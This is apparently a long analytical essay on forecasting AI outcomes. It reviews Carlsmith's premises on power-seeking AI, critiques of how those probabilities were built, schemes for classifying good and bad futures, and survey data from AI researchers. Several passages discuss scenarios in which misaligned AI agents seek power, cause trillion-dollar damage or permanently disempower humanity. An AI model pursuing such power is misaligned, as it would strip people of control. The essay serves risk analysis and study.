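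The later premises need revising too, because they are conditional on the earlier ones. Carlsmith's 40% for the difficulty of alignment covered every possible arrival date up to 2070, and he noted that 50 years is a long time to make progress. If agents arrive decades before 2070, researchers have less time to prepare and there are more years in which something can go wrong. Soares would give humanity much better odds if human-level AI came after 2070. These considerations raise the estimated risk. Experience with real agents could raise or lower it, and a proper update would have to go through the last four premises one at a time.

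### Objections to multiplying many steps

In his review, Soares argued that the method itself produces low numbers, a problem known as the multi-stage fallacy. People don't like to sound overconfident, so they tend to give each step a moderate probability. If every step gets about one half, a six-step argument ends up near 1.6% and a three-step argument near 12.5%. He worried that Carlsmith's 5%, which is between the two, mostly reflected the number of steps.

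Soares also pointed out that someone could write a chain of conditions for survival instead. For example, survival might require at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy alignment problem and a competent research community. With his illustrative probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, the chance of survival would be 22.5%. In Carlsmith's calculation, humanity avoids catastrophe if any premise fails, whereas Soares thinks several things have to go right before people are safe.

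Carlsmith replied that some predictions do require many things to happen. If someone predicts that you will win the lottery and then get struck by lightning while a shark is eating you, you should multiply the probabilities. He thought that nearly any story of catastrophe from power-seeking AI had to include trillion-dollar damage and the loss of human power, so he hadn't added those steps artificially. A shorter version of the argument in his appendix has three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and also comes to about 5%. The match is weak evidence, as he more or less concedes, because he was already used to thinking in terms of the longer version. He also objected that the chain for survival isn't strict, since people might survive with less than 20 years to prepare. Sempere (2023), in *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk*, adds that this kind of model might give low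 answers because of the topic itself, not because the method is biased.

A subtler mistake is to ignore what the earlier steps imply about the later ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the world's governments and companies are equally likely to be competent or incompetent. If they are competent, a trillion-dollar failure has a 40% chance of happening and, if it happens, a 10% chance of leading to permanent disempowerment. If they are incompetent, the figures are 90% and 70%. The averages are 65% and 40%, the same as Carlsmith's numbers. But a trillion-dollar failure is evidence of incompetence, so the chance that it leads to disempowerment is (0.5 × 0.4 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.7) / 0.65, or about 52%. Using 40% instead would put the risk of catastrophe at 5.1% when it should be 6.6%, and the chance of a costly failure that people bring under control at 8.1% when it should be 6.6%.

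Carlsmith asked for probabilities that take the earlier premises into account, and he warned that people find this hard. In his replies to Soares, he agreed that something like general incompetence or a very fast increase in AI capabilities could link several premises, and said that a good model should include such causes as separate premises.

Good Judgment, a forecasting company, later put the six premises to superforecasters. *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (Carlsmith 2023) reports their median answers as 80%, 90%, 58%, 25%, 5% and 40%. These multiply to about 0.2%, but the superforecasters' overall estimate was 1%. The gap may reflect the bias that Soares described. It could also arise because the median of a group's overall estimates need not equal the product of its medians for the separate steps. The table below shows the exits calculated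 from their answers and from six numbers that Soares chose off the cuff: 85%, 100%, 90%, 95%, 95% and 100%.

| Outcome by 2070 | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters, 2023 | Soares, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advanced agents | 35% | 20% | 15% |
| No strong incentive to build them | 13% | 8% | 0% |
| Alignment not much harder | 31% | 30% | 8.5% |
| No trillion-dollar failure | 7% | 31% | 4% |
| Costly failures, no permanent disempowerment | 8% | 10% | 4% |
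| Disempowerment, no catastrophe | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0% |
| Existential catastrophe | 5% | 0.2% | 69% |

By this calculation the superforecasters' risk of catastrophe is about a twenty-fifth of Carlsmith's, but they give a slightly higher probability than he does to costly failures that stop short of permanent disempowerment. Their optimism comes mostly from the last three premises. They doubt that misaligned agents will do $1 trillion of damage, and if it happens they think people will almost certainly keep control. They also think permanent disempowerment would more likely than not fall short of an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith considers this last disagreement largely ethical, and says it gives him even less reason to defer to their forecasts.

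The superforecasters also gave a 6% chance of existential catastrophe from out-of-control AGI by 2200 if AGI arrives by 2070, so part of their remainder may consist of catastrophes after the deadline. About half of Soares's remainder consists of worlds where advanced agents haven't arrived by 2070. He thought his real estimate was higher than 69%, and a quick calculation with the three-premise version gave him 77%.

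In the Alignment Newsletter, Rohin Shah assigned his own probabilities to the argument's premises without looking at Carlsmith's and got 3%. The two totals are similar, but Shah and Carlsmith may have disagreed about individual premises.

The reviewers' most useful disagreement is about whether the world could recover from a huge AI failure. Aschenbrenner (2021), in *Alignment report reviewer questions*, expects correction to be much easier than Carlsmith does. He argues that a misaligned agent would appear in a world full of other advanced AI systems, including ones that defend computer networks, and that rival powers would hold it in check as they do one another. He suggests that, if necessary, the US Navy could stop shipments of computer chips and fire missiles at the agent's data centres.

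Carlsmith answered that competition among AI systems wouldn't necessarily protect people, because humans compete with one another all the time and chimpanzees are still powerless. Even if Aschenbrenner is right, some of the probability he takes away from catastrophe goes to worlds where navies blockade chip shipments.

Soares thinks few such worlds exist. An agent that could do $1 trillion of damage but couldn't kill everyone would need abilities within a narrow range, and AI progress might pass through that range in a weekend. He doesn't expect people to learn much from a failure of that size anyway. Covid did $10 trillion of damage, and he predicted that governments still wouldn't ban research that makes viruses more dangerous. Carlsmith found the example fairly compelling, but pointed to the strong public reaction to Chernobyl and Three Mile Island, which were much smaller disasters. If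 Soares is right about the narrow range, very few of the futures without catastrophe include a recovery from an enormous AI disaster.

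## Choosing categories for the futures without catastrophe

Nearly every way that one of Carlsmith's premises could fail leads to both good and terrible worlds, so his premises can't sort the futures without catastrophe by how well they go. Sorting them that way requires categories based on a scale, and people who write about the long-term future use two. A present-day scale compares a future with today's world, and a potential scale compares it with the best that humanity could achieve. The five-part question that the research group AI Impacts asks AI researchers is close to a present-day scale, while the term "disappointing future" only makes sense on a potential scale.

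The same future can score near the top on the present-day scale and near zero on the potential scale, so a forecaster who doesn't name the scale can sound pessimistic while expecting everyone's grandchildren to have wonderful lives.

### One utopia, two scores

Common-sense utopia, the first section's world of a hundred billion free and extremely happy people, is about as good as a future can get by present-day standards. Hardly anyone alive now has a life as good as an ordinary life there.

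William MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, gives the potential scale exact definitions. He wrote the relevant essay with Fin Moorhouse, a colleague at Forethought, and they distinguish three levels:

- A best feasible future is at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. Only about one future in 10,000 would be better.
- A near-best future, which they also call a eutopia, has at least 90% of the value of a best feasible future.
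- A mostly-great future has at least 50% of that value.

The best feasible future scores 1, and extinction scores 0, provided that no morally valuable successors replace humanity. Any other future scores p if it is exactly as good as a gamble with a probability p of the best feasible future and extinction otherwise. For example, a future that is as good as a 30% chance of the best and a 70% chance of extinction scores 0.3. A mostly-great future is at least as good as a coin toss between the best and extinction, so it scores at least 0.5.

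Most people would score common-sense utopia highly by this method. *Beyond Existential Risk* reports its authors' intuition that no future could be good enough to justify trading common-sense utopia for a 0.1% chance of that future and a 99.9% chance of painless extinction. Refusing that gamble shows only that the utopia scores more than 0.001, but the essay adds that the utopia seems to have a significant fraction of the best possible value by ordinary moral standards.

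Moorhouse and MacAskill think the intuition is probably wrong, and the utopia's size is one reason it might be. Its hundred billion people are about twelve times today's population, but a galaxy full of flourishing lives could be worth billions of times more than a future that never leaves the solar system, at least to someone who adds up everyone's wellbeing. If the best feasible future were a billion times better than common-sense utopia, the utopia would score 0.000000001. A one-in-a-million chance of the best future, with extinction otherwise, would then be a thousand times better than a guaranteed utopia. Some readers will take that as a reason to distrust their intuitions about large numbers, and others as a reason not to add up wellbeing in this way. Someone who agrees on every fact about the utopia, but thinks that extra happy people add little beyond the first hundred billion, might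 score it at 0.9.

Size is only one reason near-best futures may be hard to reach. If they are, Moorhouse and MacAskill write, we should hope for a 60–40 gamble between a near-best future and extinction rather than a guarantee of many futures that seem truly wonderful. A near-best future is worth at least 0.9, so a 60% chance of one has an expected value of at least 0.54. Moorhouse and MacAskill distinguish hoping for the gamble from choosing it, since a person can think it has the better expected outcome and still think it very wrong to take such a risk with other people's lives.

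In *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, Moorhouse also warns that low scores can suggest a barren, hollow future when the world in question might be wildly better than ours. Its joy, freedom and discovery would be real, and could dwarf all the good that people have enjoyed so far. A world that scores 0.00001 may be one that nearly everyone alive today would be desperate to move to.

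### What each scale leaves uncertain

MacAskill says we should assume that we have almost no idea what the top of the potential scale looks like, because people still have so much to learn about ethics and what is physically possible. If we learned that people could never settle other stars, common-sense utopia might jump from nearly 0 to nearly 1 on the scale without any change in its inhabitants' lives. The percentile also needs a fixed probability distribution. If the top moved whenever expectations changed, a policy that improved every possible future would also raise the top, so it would seem to achieve much less than it did. Moorhouse and MacAskill therefore use the judgment of an imagined observer who is far better informed than we are. This keeps the top fixed, but forecasters can't look up where it is.

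The gambles work only for someone who can rank any two uncertain prospects and whose rankings are consistent in the ways that expected utility theory requires. Some reasonable moral views don't allow this. For example, a person may compare a small world of deep friendships with a huge world of mild pleasures and think that neither is better than the other, and that they aren't equally good either.

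The cut-offs at 90% and 50% were chosen for convenience. The scale is defined so that moving from 10% to 20% of the best feasible value is worth as much as moving from 45% to 55%, though only the second improvement produces a mostly-great future. A forecast that gave only the probability of a mostly-great future would not reflect the first improvement.

A present-day scale is easier to use because we know what today is like, but it still requires judgments about whose wellbeing counts. Moorhouse and MacAskill think that the suffering of farmed animals may outweigh most or all of the gains in human wellbeing over the last few centuries. Someone who agrees might regard the end of factory farming as a bigger improvement than a doubling of everyone's income. A present-day scale also doesn't distinguish between very good futures, since a common-sense utopia and a galaxy of such utopias are both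 "far better than today".

### From strong utopia to strong dystopia

*Superintelligent AI is necessary for an amazing future, but far from sufficient* (Soares and Bensinger, 2022) gives the most detailed categories of value. Nate Soares supplied the views and probabilities, and Rob Bensinger devised most of the categories. In their definitions, the "reachable universe" is the part of the universe humanity could get to before meeting a physical limit or the defended borders of an advanced alien civilization.

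| Category | Definition |
|---|---|
| Strong utopia | At least 95% of the future's potential value |
| Weak utopia | Loses more than 5% of the potential, but is at least as good as filling the reachable universe with computers that run glorious human civilizations, where lives are richer and far fewer bad things happen for no reason |
| Pretty good | Worse than weak utopia, but at least as good as filling the reachable universe with lives like that of a typical, fairly happy person in 2022 |
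| Conscious meh | Worse than pretty good but no worse than an empty universe, with a lot of conscious experience |
| Unconscious meh | The same range of value, with little or no conscious experience |
| Weak dystopia | Worse than an empty universe, but not a strong dystopia |
| Strong dystopia | About as bad as physically possible |

These categories combine both scales. "Pretty good" measures the quality of a life against the present day and the number of lives against what is physically reachable. To someone who adds up wellbeing, a hundred billion wonderfully happy people near one star are worth far less than a universe full of fairly happy ones. That person would class common-sense utopia as a "conscious meh", which is odd to ordinary readers.

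The definitions don't require people to add up wellbeing, though. One reader began filling in probabilities but stopped because it wasn't clear whose values to use. The reader suggested the values humanity would hold after long, well-informed reflection, but the reply was to use your own conception of what is good. This works for one person, but two people who do it may put the same world in different categories. We would then learn little from comparing their percentages about what they expect to happen.

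Soares gave odds for the seven categories in four scenarios, and called them rough and unstable. In one scenario, humanity solves all the problems of aiming superintelligence at what people would ideally want, and he puts nearly all the probability on strong utopia. In another, people deploy a superintelligence with other aims, and he expects it to turn the reachable universe into a valueless wasteland, which would be one of the two "meh" categories. In a third, a randomly chosen alien species that has solved its own alignment problem takes over tomorrow. He thinks the aliens would probably do drastically better than a misaligned AI built by humans, and plausibly drastically worse than humans on their own, but he finds the second comparison much harder to predict.

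He spreads his odds widely for the last scenario, in which humans carry on indefinitely without superintelligence. He doesn't believe this could really happen, so he imagines that someone running our universe as a simulation keeps blocking the technology. Even then he gives odds of 4 to 1 that aliens or their AI systems eventually overpower humanity. His probabilities are 50% for evolved aliens, 30% for a misaligned AI that aliens built, and 20% for humans staying in control. The chance of any category is therefore a weighted average:

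P(category) = 0.5 × P(category if evolved aliens rule) + 0.3 × P(category if a misaligned alien AI rules) + 0.2 × P(category if humans keep control)

If a misaligned alien AI also produces a valueless wasteland, about 30 percentage points go to the "meh" categories before anyone considers what humans would do. The 30% is close to a guess, since it fits his "wild" estimate that a third of technologically advanced species destroy themselves with misaligned AI. A reader who thinks humanity will never meet aliens can ignore most of this spread and ask what humans would do with the universe if left alone.

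Soares's near-certainty about strong utopia supports the near-utopia reading less than it appears to, because it assumes that people successfully aim superintelligence at what they would ideally want. That demanding condition rules out a dictator with an obedient AI, which Carlsmith's model would count as aligned, along with most of the other ways a surviving civilization could go wrong. Soares was also pessimistic about humanity's chances of meeting it. His odds are therefore evidence about what an ideally directed superintelligence could do, rather than an estimate of how good the future will be if AI doesn't kill us.

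### Sorting by kind of world

*Five Worlds of AI* (2023), by the computer scientists Scott Aaronson and Boaz Barak, sorts futures mainly by what happens with the technology. They modelled their list on five worlds that Russell Impagliazzo described for complexity theory in 1995. The right-hand column below shows where each of their worlds would go among the categories from the earlier sections.

| World | What happens | Where it would go |
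|---|---|---|
| AI-Fizzle | AI stalls or costs too much, and changes society only modestly | Mediocre if little else changes, but a war could make it troubled |
| Futurama | AI has as much effect as the industrial revolution, remains a tool, and on the whole does great good | Mediocre or flourishing |
| AI-Dystopia | AI is about as capable as in Futurama, but brings mass surveillance, lost jobs and a tiny rich elite | Troubled, or existential catastrophe if permanent |
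| Singularia | Self-improving AI systems treat people as benevolent gods might, and provide unlimited abundance | Flourishing, unless the loss of human control counts as doom |
| Paperclipalypse | Superintelligent AI wipes out humanity through hostility or indifference | Existential catastrophe |

A list like this is more useful than a scale of value for deciding what to do. Aaronson and Barak suggest antitrust and open-science rules to keep Futurama from turning into AI-Dystopia, because the main danger there is that a few companies or governments gain too much power. If Paperclipalypse is coming, they think anything short of a worldwide, militarily enforced shutdown might delay it by only a few years. A forecaster who reported a 20% chance of a score below 0.1 would not help a regulator choose between these responses.

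But the five worlds overlap, and they may not cover every future. Impagliazzo's worlds correspond to mathematical conjectures that exclude one another, whereas Aaronson and Barak chose extreme cases. They say that the real future may mix these worlds, move from one to another, or match none of them. They also point out that some people might call a future Futurama while others call it AI-Dystopia, as people now disagree about whether modern capitalism is a triumph or a disaster. When the physicist John Preskill asked where to put a world in which everyone becomes a cyborg, Aaronson replied that it would probably be Singularia to people who would love such a life, AI-Dystopia to those who would hate it, and Futurama to everyone else. Another reader said the list lacked a world that changes quickly and dramatically, with so much good and bad mixed together that people can't agree whether it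 is an improvement.

Forecasters have still used the list as if it covered everything. Metaculus' *Which of Scott Aaronson's five AI worlds will come to pass?* (2024) closes at the end of 2049. With 245 forecasters, it showed 30.6% for Futurama, 24.4% for AI-Dystopia and 19% for Singularia, which leaves 26% for everything else. Futurama and AI-Dystopia add up to 55%, so the forecasters apparently thought it more likely than not that AI would bring enormous change and remain a tool. The split between the two is much harder to interpret, because it partly reflects how forecasters expect ordinary people to fare and partly their guess about whether the person who settles the question in 2050 will approve of the result.

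### Four tests for a set of categories

Probabilities add up to 100% only if every future belongs to exactly one category. The categories must not overlap, so the definitions need a rule for worlds with both good and bad features. They must also cover every future, including dull ones. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes outcomes by three features: biological survival, the capacities of civilization, and whether people have meaningful control over their lives. This is a good way to describe a comfortable but powerless humanity, which has the first two features but not the third. But the paper says that its diagram of outcomes is not an exhaustive partition, so the probabilities of its branches need not add up to 100%.

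A third test is whether the categories separate permanent conditions from temporary ones. Lock-in is the point at which a distribution of power, values or institutions becomes effectively permanent. *Beyond Existential Risk* lists several things that could become locked in after AGI, including a world government, the legal rights of digital minds, and the ownership of resources in space. Two mediocre worlds in 2100 could have the same incomes, diseases and quarrels, but in one people can still change how they live, while in the other a world government has permanently fixed today's arrangements. They would score the same on a present-day scale but might score very differently on a potential scale.

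Finally, we need a category for futures that we couldn't classify even if we knew what would happen in them. An example is a world that runs on billions of digital workers, when nobody can establish whether they feel anything. A forecaster who just can't decide whether to expect a flourishing world or a troubled one should divide the probability between those two categories instead.

### Flourishing, mediocre, troubled and unclassified

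The three worlds from the first section pass these tests if a forecaster applies them in a fixed order, at a stated date, after setting aside whatever the doom figure already counts:

1. If a comparison with today makes no sense, or depends on a moral question that the forecaster can't settle, the future is unclassified.
2. If life is worse than today for many people, say more than a tenth of the population, the world is troubled.
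3. If the world is secure and life is far better than today for nearly everyone, it is flourishing.
4. Everything else is mediocre.

The order settles the mixed cases. A world where seven billion people are rich and a billion live under a brutal police state is troubled. If everyone is rich but any of a dozen governments could destroy civilization, the world isn't secure, so it counts as mediocre, even though many of its inhabitants would be very happy with it. The one-tenth line is arbitrary, and another forecaster could reasonably draw it at a twentieth, as long as they write it down before choosing the probabilities.

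Permanence should be a separate question, because dividing each class into permanent and temporary versions would double the number of classes. A troubled world with no way out is an existential catastrophe by Ord's definition, so "troubled" should mean that recovery is still possible. For the other classes, a forecaster can also give the chance that the world is already locked in. Some definitions of doom include a permanently mediocre world and others don't, so it belongs in the mediocre class only if the doom probability doesn't already include it.

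Unclassified futures might include a gentle handover to AI successors that share human values, or the comfortable disempowerment that most respondents to the forum poll did not call doom. Singularia could also be unclassified, because some forecasters won't know whether to call it flourishing when its people have everything they want except a say in what the AI systems do.

These classes use a present-day scale because people can picture the worlds and later check which one they got. Nobody in 2100 will be able to measure what fraction of the best feasible value humanity is on course to achieve. The drawback is that "flourishing" covers everything from a modest, secure prosperity to a near-best future. The word also means something different here than it does for MacAskill, who uses "Flourishing" for the expected value of the future on the potential scale if humanity survives. Anyone who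 cares about the difference between modest and near-best futures can also ask how likely each class is to lead to a mostly-great future. Ada, from the first section, gave a flourishing world a 72% chance. If she thinks that a quarter of such worlds lead to a mostly-great future and that no other world does, her probability of a mostly-great future is 0.72 × 0.25, or 18%. She can be optimistic about the coming century and still think that humanity will probably miss most of what it could achieve.

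Another reason to use few categories is that people's probabilities lean towards an even split over whatever categories they are offered, as Fox and Clemen (2005) show in *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis*. They suggest that people start by giving every category the same chance and then don't adjust enough. On the seven-category list, someone with no opinion would start with a 29% chance (2/7) of a future worse than an empty universe, because two of the seven categories are dystopias.

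A simple invented model shows how much this could matter. Suppose a forecaster's answer gives 70% weight to their real belief and 30% to an even split across the categories, and they really believe a troubled world has a 10% chance. With four categories, they would report 0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × 25%, or 14.5%, for a troubled world. If the survey splits troubled worlds into repression, repeated disasters and war, three of the six categories are troubled, and their total rises to 0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × 50%, or 22%. The unclassified category is inflated in the same way. With four categories, someone who really gives it 2% would report nearly 9%, so a large unclassified share may come more from the survey's design than from what forecasters believe.

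## What people answer when asked for the whole range of outcomes

Very few surveys ask people to divide 100% among good, middling and bad futures. AI Impacts has the longest record of doing so, having surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022 and 2023. It asks them to assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist at some point, meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They then divide 100% among five possibilities for its overall impact on humanity "in the long run": extremely good (for example, rapid growth in human flourishing), on balance good, more or less neutral, on balance bad, and extremely bad (for example, human extinction).

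For its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), AI Impacts emailed about 20,000 people who had published at six leading AI venues the year before, and offered them $50 to take part. About 15% of those with working addresses responded. The 2,704 people who answered this question gave, on average, a 23% probability to an extremely good impact and 9% to an extremely bad one, which leaves 68% in between.

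*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, appeared in a journal in October 2025, but its respondents gave these opinions in October 2023. Their combined forecast at the time was a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047. Another wave of the survey took place in 2024, but AI Impacts' *FAQ* from October 2025 still listed its results as coming soon.

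*Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports a 2019 survey that put almost the same question to researchers who had published at two top machine-learning conferences, and to some who had answered in 2016. The survey received 373 answers. Most respondents assumed somewhat less capable machines, which collectively beat the median paid worker at more than 90% of economically relevant tasks.

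| Impact on humanity | 2019, medians | 2022, means | 2023, medians | 2023, means | Share of the 2023 remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | 20% | 24% | 10% | 23% | 25% |
| On balance good | 27% | 26% | 25% | 29% | 32% |
| More or less neutral | 16% | 18% | 20% | 21% | 23% |
| On balance bad | 10% | 17% | 15% | 18% | 20% |
| Extremely bad | 2% | 14% | 5% | 9% | – |

The last column treats "extremely bad" as the doom probability and divides the other 2023 means by the remaining 91%. By these averages, if there is no catastrophe, the chance of an extremely good impact is about one in four, and the chance that AI has done more harm than good is one in five.

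The surveys also show how tracking only the doom figure can hide changes in opinion over time. The median probability of an extremely bad impact was 5% in both 2016 and 2022, while the median for an extremely good impact fell from 20% to 10%.

Zhang and colleagues summarized each distribution in one number by scoring the five outcomes from +2 for extremely good to −2 for extremely bad. The average was 0.52 in 2016 and 0.59 in 2019, about halfway between "neutral" and "on balance good". Scoring the later means the same way gives about 0.3 for 2022 and 0.4 for 2023, so researchers still leaned towards optimism, but less than before. However, the scale spaces the outcomes equally, so the difference between a somewhat harmful technology and human extinction counts the same as the difference between a neutral technology and a somewhat useful one.

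### What medians and averages hide

The medians in the table add up to only 75%, both in 2019 and in 2023, because each is the middle answer for one outcome, and different people supply the middle answers. If three people each put 100% on a different one of three outcomes, the median for every outcome is 0%, although all three are certain about the future. The means do add up to 100%, apart from rounding, and in 2023 researchers put an average of 68% on the outcomes between extremely good and extremely bad. Subtracting the medians for those two extremes (10% and 5%) from 100% would wrongly give 85%.

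Medians are better than means for learning about individuals. Half of the 2023 respondents gave an extremely good impact a probability of 10% or less. The mean was 23% because a minority gave much higher answers. If more than about 26% of respondents had given an extremely good impact a probability of at least 90%, the mean would have been above 23% even if everyone else had answered zero (0.26 × 90% = 23.4%). So at most about a quarter of these researchers could have combined a doom probability of 10% or less with the near-utopia reading.

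The 2023 means don't show how much researchers disagreed or how unsure each of them was. They would be the same if every researcher had given exactly those five numbers, or if 23% had been certain of an extremely good impact, 29% certain of a good one, and so on. In fact, individual answers varied, and most researchers were unsure which way things would go, although a few were close to certain. Grace and colleagues found that 64% of respondents gave some probability to both an extremely good and an extremely bad impact. About two thirds thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, and nearly half of these optimists still gave an extremely bad impact at least 5%. Among the pessimists, 59% gave an extremely good impact at least 5%.

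AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* (2023) shows that the share of researchers who gave a probability of 50% or more to an extremely bad impact rose from 3% in 2016 to 9% in 2022, while the median probability stayed the same.

### Good compared with what?

The five answers describe the impact of a technology, while the categories from the previous section describe the state of the world, so "extremely good" doesn't have to mean a flourishing world, or "more or less neutral" a mediocre one. Suppose that by 2150 machines have cured cancer and malaria, but a nuclear war unrelated to AI has destroyed fifty cities. A respondent could fairly call the impact of AI good even though the world would still be troubled. The impact could also be neutral in a flourishing world, if people would have built that world without the machines.

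"On balance" is also a problem because people may weigh gains and losses differently. If average incomes triple while a third of countries become police states, one respondent will call the result good and another bad, even if they agree on every fact. Even AI Impacts, which wrote the question, read more into it than the wording supports. It added the two lowest categories in 2022 and concluded that researchers put 31% of their credence on AI making the world "markedly worse", but "on balance bad" also covers AI doing slightly more harm than good.

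The top category is also vague. Rapid growth in human flourishing might mean a future close to the best humanity could achieve or another century like the last one, when life expectancy rose by decades in most countries. The 23% is therefore probably too high an estimate for a near-best future, and readers cannot tell by how much.

Each respondent in 2023 also got one of three questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and the wording changed the answers in a way that is hard to defend.

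| Question | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad impact, as one of five outcomes | 5% | 9% |
| Extinction or disempowerment caused by AI advances | 5% | 16.2% |
| The same, because humans cannot control AI | 10% | 19.4% |
| The same as the second row, within 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |

Extinction and permanent disempowerment should both count as extremely bad, so the first row should have the highest probability, but it has the lowest mean. The third row covers only one way for AI to cause the outcome in the second, yet respondents gave it higher probabilities. Random groups of respondents answered the last three questions, so the researchers contradicted themselves as a group between those rows, though individuals may not have.

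People's tendency to spread probability evenly over the options may explain part of the gap. An even split gives 20% to each of five outcomes, but 50% to each answer to a yes-or-no question. This can't explain the whole gap, because the median is 5% in both of the first two rows, so the difference between their means must come mostly from people who gave high answers. Someone looking for the average AI researcher's doom probability in 2023 could choose anything from 9% to 19%, which would leave between 91% and 81% for the remainder.

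### Smaller polls and individual answers

*“Disappointing Futures” Might Be As Important As Existential Risks* (2020) found almost no published predictions about futures in which humanity survives but never achieves its potential, so it collected some through a Facebook group for polls about effective altruism. Twelve people answered. On average, they gave humanity a 19% chance of achieving its long-term potential and a 39% chance of surviving and avoiding dystopia but never achieving that potential. The remaining 42% is the implied chance of an existential catastrophe, whereas people usually estimate the chance of doom and leave the futures without catastrophe as the remainder. By these averages, humanity's chance of achieving its potential if it avoids catastrophe is 19/58, or 33%.

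With so few answers, the averages are very uncertain. The standard deviation for the middle outcome was 35 percentage points, which gives a standard error of about 10 points (35/√12). On every question, at least one person answered 0.1% or less and at least one answered 90% or more. The median chance of achieving humanity's potential was only 8%. Respondents also gave the chance that the long-term future would be better than today's world, but less than 1,000 times better. The average, 41%, was close to the average for missed potential, but some people gave very different answers to the two questions. They may have had different ideas of what humanity's potential was.

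The essay's own odds are deliberately rough and add up to slightly more than 100%. It gives a 1 in 2 chance of a fast existential catastrophe, 1 in 3 of a long-lasting civilization that is bad or only weakly good, 1 in 6 of one that is fairly good but far below what it could be, and 1 in 50 of humanity fulfilling its potential. By these numbers, if humanity avoids a fast catastrophe, it has about a 4% chance of fulfilling its potential.

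He also answered some related questions and compared his answers with those two other people had published. The three put the probability that human-inspired colonization of space would cause net suffering, if it happened, at 72%, 40% and 1%. The first thought colonization would probably be a bad outcome, while the last was almost sure it would not be. Neither view depends much on how likely AI is to kill everyone.

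Paul Christiano published several probabilities together in 2023 because people had been confusing them with one another. He gave a 22% chance of an AI takeover, and a 20% chance that most humans would die within ten years of the arrival of AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete. He gave a 46% chance that humanity would irreversibly mess up its future within the same ten years, which is 24 points higher than his estimate for takeover. About 9 of those points are futures in which most people die without a takeover, for example in a war, and roughly 15 are futures in which most people survive and AI systems don't take over, but humanity still ruins its prospects.

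Christiano didn't divide the other 54%. One reader objected that some futures would be neither good nor irreversibly ruined, such as one in which AI keeps a dictator alive and in power for thousands of years. Humanity's recovery might then depend on whether the dictator became kinder with age. If recovery is still possible, that future belongs in the 54%. So does any catastrophe that strikes more than ten years after powerful AI arrives.

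Christiano warned readers to treat his percentages as having half a significant figure, and said he might answer 50% one day, 66% the next and 33% the day after. If his 46% varied between 33% and 66%, the remainder would range from 34% to 67%. He advised people not to defer to any of his numbers, especially numbers on topics outside his own work on takeover.

Another AI researcher replied with a split that left room for not knowing. This researcher put 33% on outcomes that wouldn't fit any of the categories. In the other 67%, people had a 10% chance of misusing AI catastrophically. Otherwise there was a 40% chance that AI systems would be able to take over before anyone solved alignment, and a 60% chance of the reverse. The calculation runs as follows:

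- Takeover: 0.67 × 0.90 × 0.40 = 24%
- Catastrophic misuse: 0.67 × 0.10 = 7%
- "Doom", the total of these two: 31%
- "Fine": 0.67 × 0.90 × 0.60 = 36%
- Unknown: 33%

The 33% is a useful admission, but it differs from the unclassified category in the previous section, since most of the researcher's unknown futures would presumably be flourishing, mediocre or troubled once somebody described them. "Fine" covers every future in which alignment comes first and nobody misuses AI catastrophically, so it could include a great deal of poverty and repression. The researcher also thought that many people would live reasonable lives in about half of the takeover scenarios, so part of the 31% might be more comfortable than part of the 36%.

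People who think catastrophe is unlikely sometimes write down what they expect instead, usually without probabilities. In one forum discussion, a commenter who put the chance of dying because of AI this century at about 40% gave several reasons for not going higher. Nobody has ever created a species much more intelligent than their own, and AI might understand what people want and give it to them. The world might also slow down AI research and solve alignment in time. These reasons to expect survival imply very different futures. Life in 2100 might be much like life today if superhuman AI proves impossible, but wonderful, or at least very strange, if AI gives everyone what they want.

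A second commenter gave a less than 10% chance to a sudden takeover that quickly kills everyone, but a higher figure for extinction or disempowerment from any cause. This person expected AI to become better than humans at almost any cognitive task and people to eventually retire from all jobs. Readers then asked how long humans would remain in control. One argued that subtle misalignment could destroy nearly all of the future's value in this scenario, which would be an existential catastrophe even without a sudden extinction.

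Aaronson and Barak gave no probabilities for their five worlds, so other people supplied them. An earlier reading of the Metaculus question, with 230 forecasters, had 27.1% for Futurama, 24.7% for AI-Dystopia, 20% for Singularia, 16.5% for Paperclipalypse and 11.8% for AI-Fizzle. Manifold's *Which Scott Aaronson AI world will come to pass?*, a play-money prediction market, had 38% for Singularia, 36% for Futurama, 10% for AI-Fizzle, 9% for AI-Dystopia and 7% for Paperclipalypse. With Paperclipalypse excluded, AI-Dystopia has 30% of the remaining probability on Metaculus and 10% on Manifold.

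Some of that gap may come from the different dates, since the market settles in 2150 and the Metaculus question in 2050. Neither crowd has much reason to get the answer right. According to the market's description, both dates are too late for anyone betting for profit.

The table below puts the complete answers together, along with Christiano's partial one. "Best outcome" means the best one that the respondents could choose.

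| Who answered | Best outcome | In between | Worst outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 373 AI researchers, 2019 (medians) | 20% | 27%, 16% and 10% | 2% |
| 12 members of a Facebook group, 2020 (means) | 19% | 39% | 42% |
| 559 AI researchers, 2022 (means) | 24% | 61% | 14% |
| 2,704 AI researchers, 2023 (means) | 23% | 68% | 9% |
| Paul Christiano, 2023 | Part of 54% | Part of 54% | 46% |
| A researcher replying to him, 2023 | 36% | 33%, unknown | 31% |
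| 230 Metaculus forecasters | 20% | 63.6% | 16.5% |
| Manifold traders | 38% | 55% | 7% |

The groups' estimates for the worst outcome range from 2% to 46%. They agree much more about the best outcome, which none of them puts above 38%. That agreement may be partly coincidental, because "extremely good", "achieves its potential" and Singularia are different outcomes. Still, few, if any, of these groups seem to think that avoiding catastrophe would make the best outcome likely.

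### The objection to asking for probabilities

In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) at University College London criticise the questions in surveys like the one in 2023. They object that the 2023 survey treated AI researchers as though they had privileged knowledge of the future. They argue that asking for predictions hides the uncertainty and diversity normal in science, and that a question about extinction leaves people no room to describe risks in their own way. They also point out that the organisation behind the survey focuses on existential risk.

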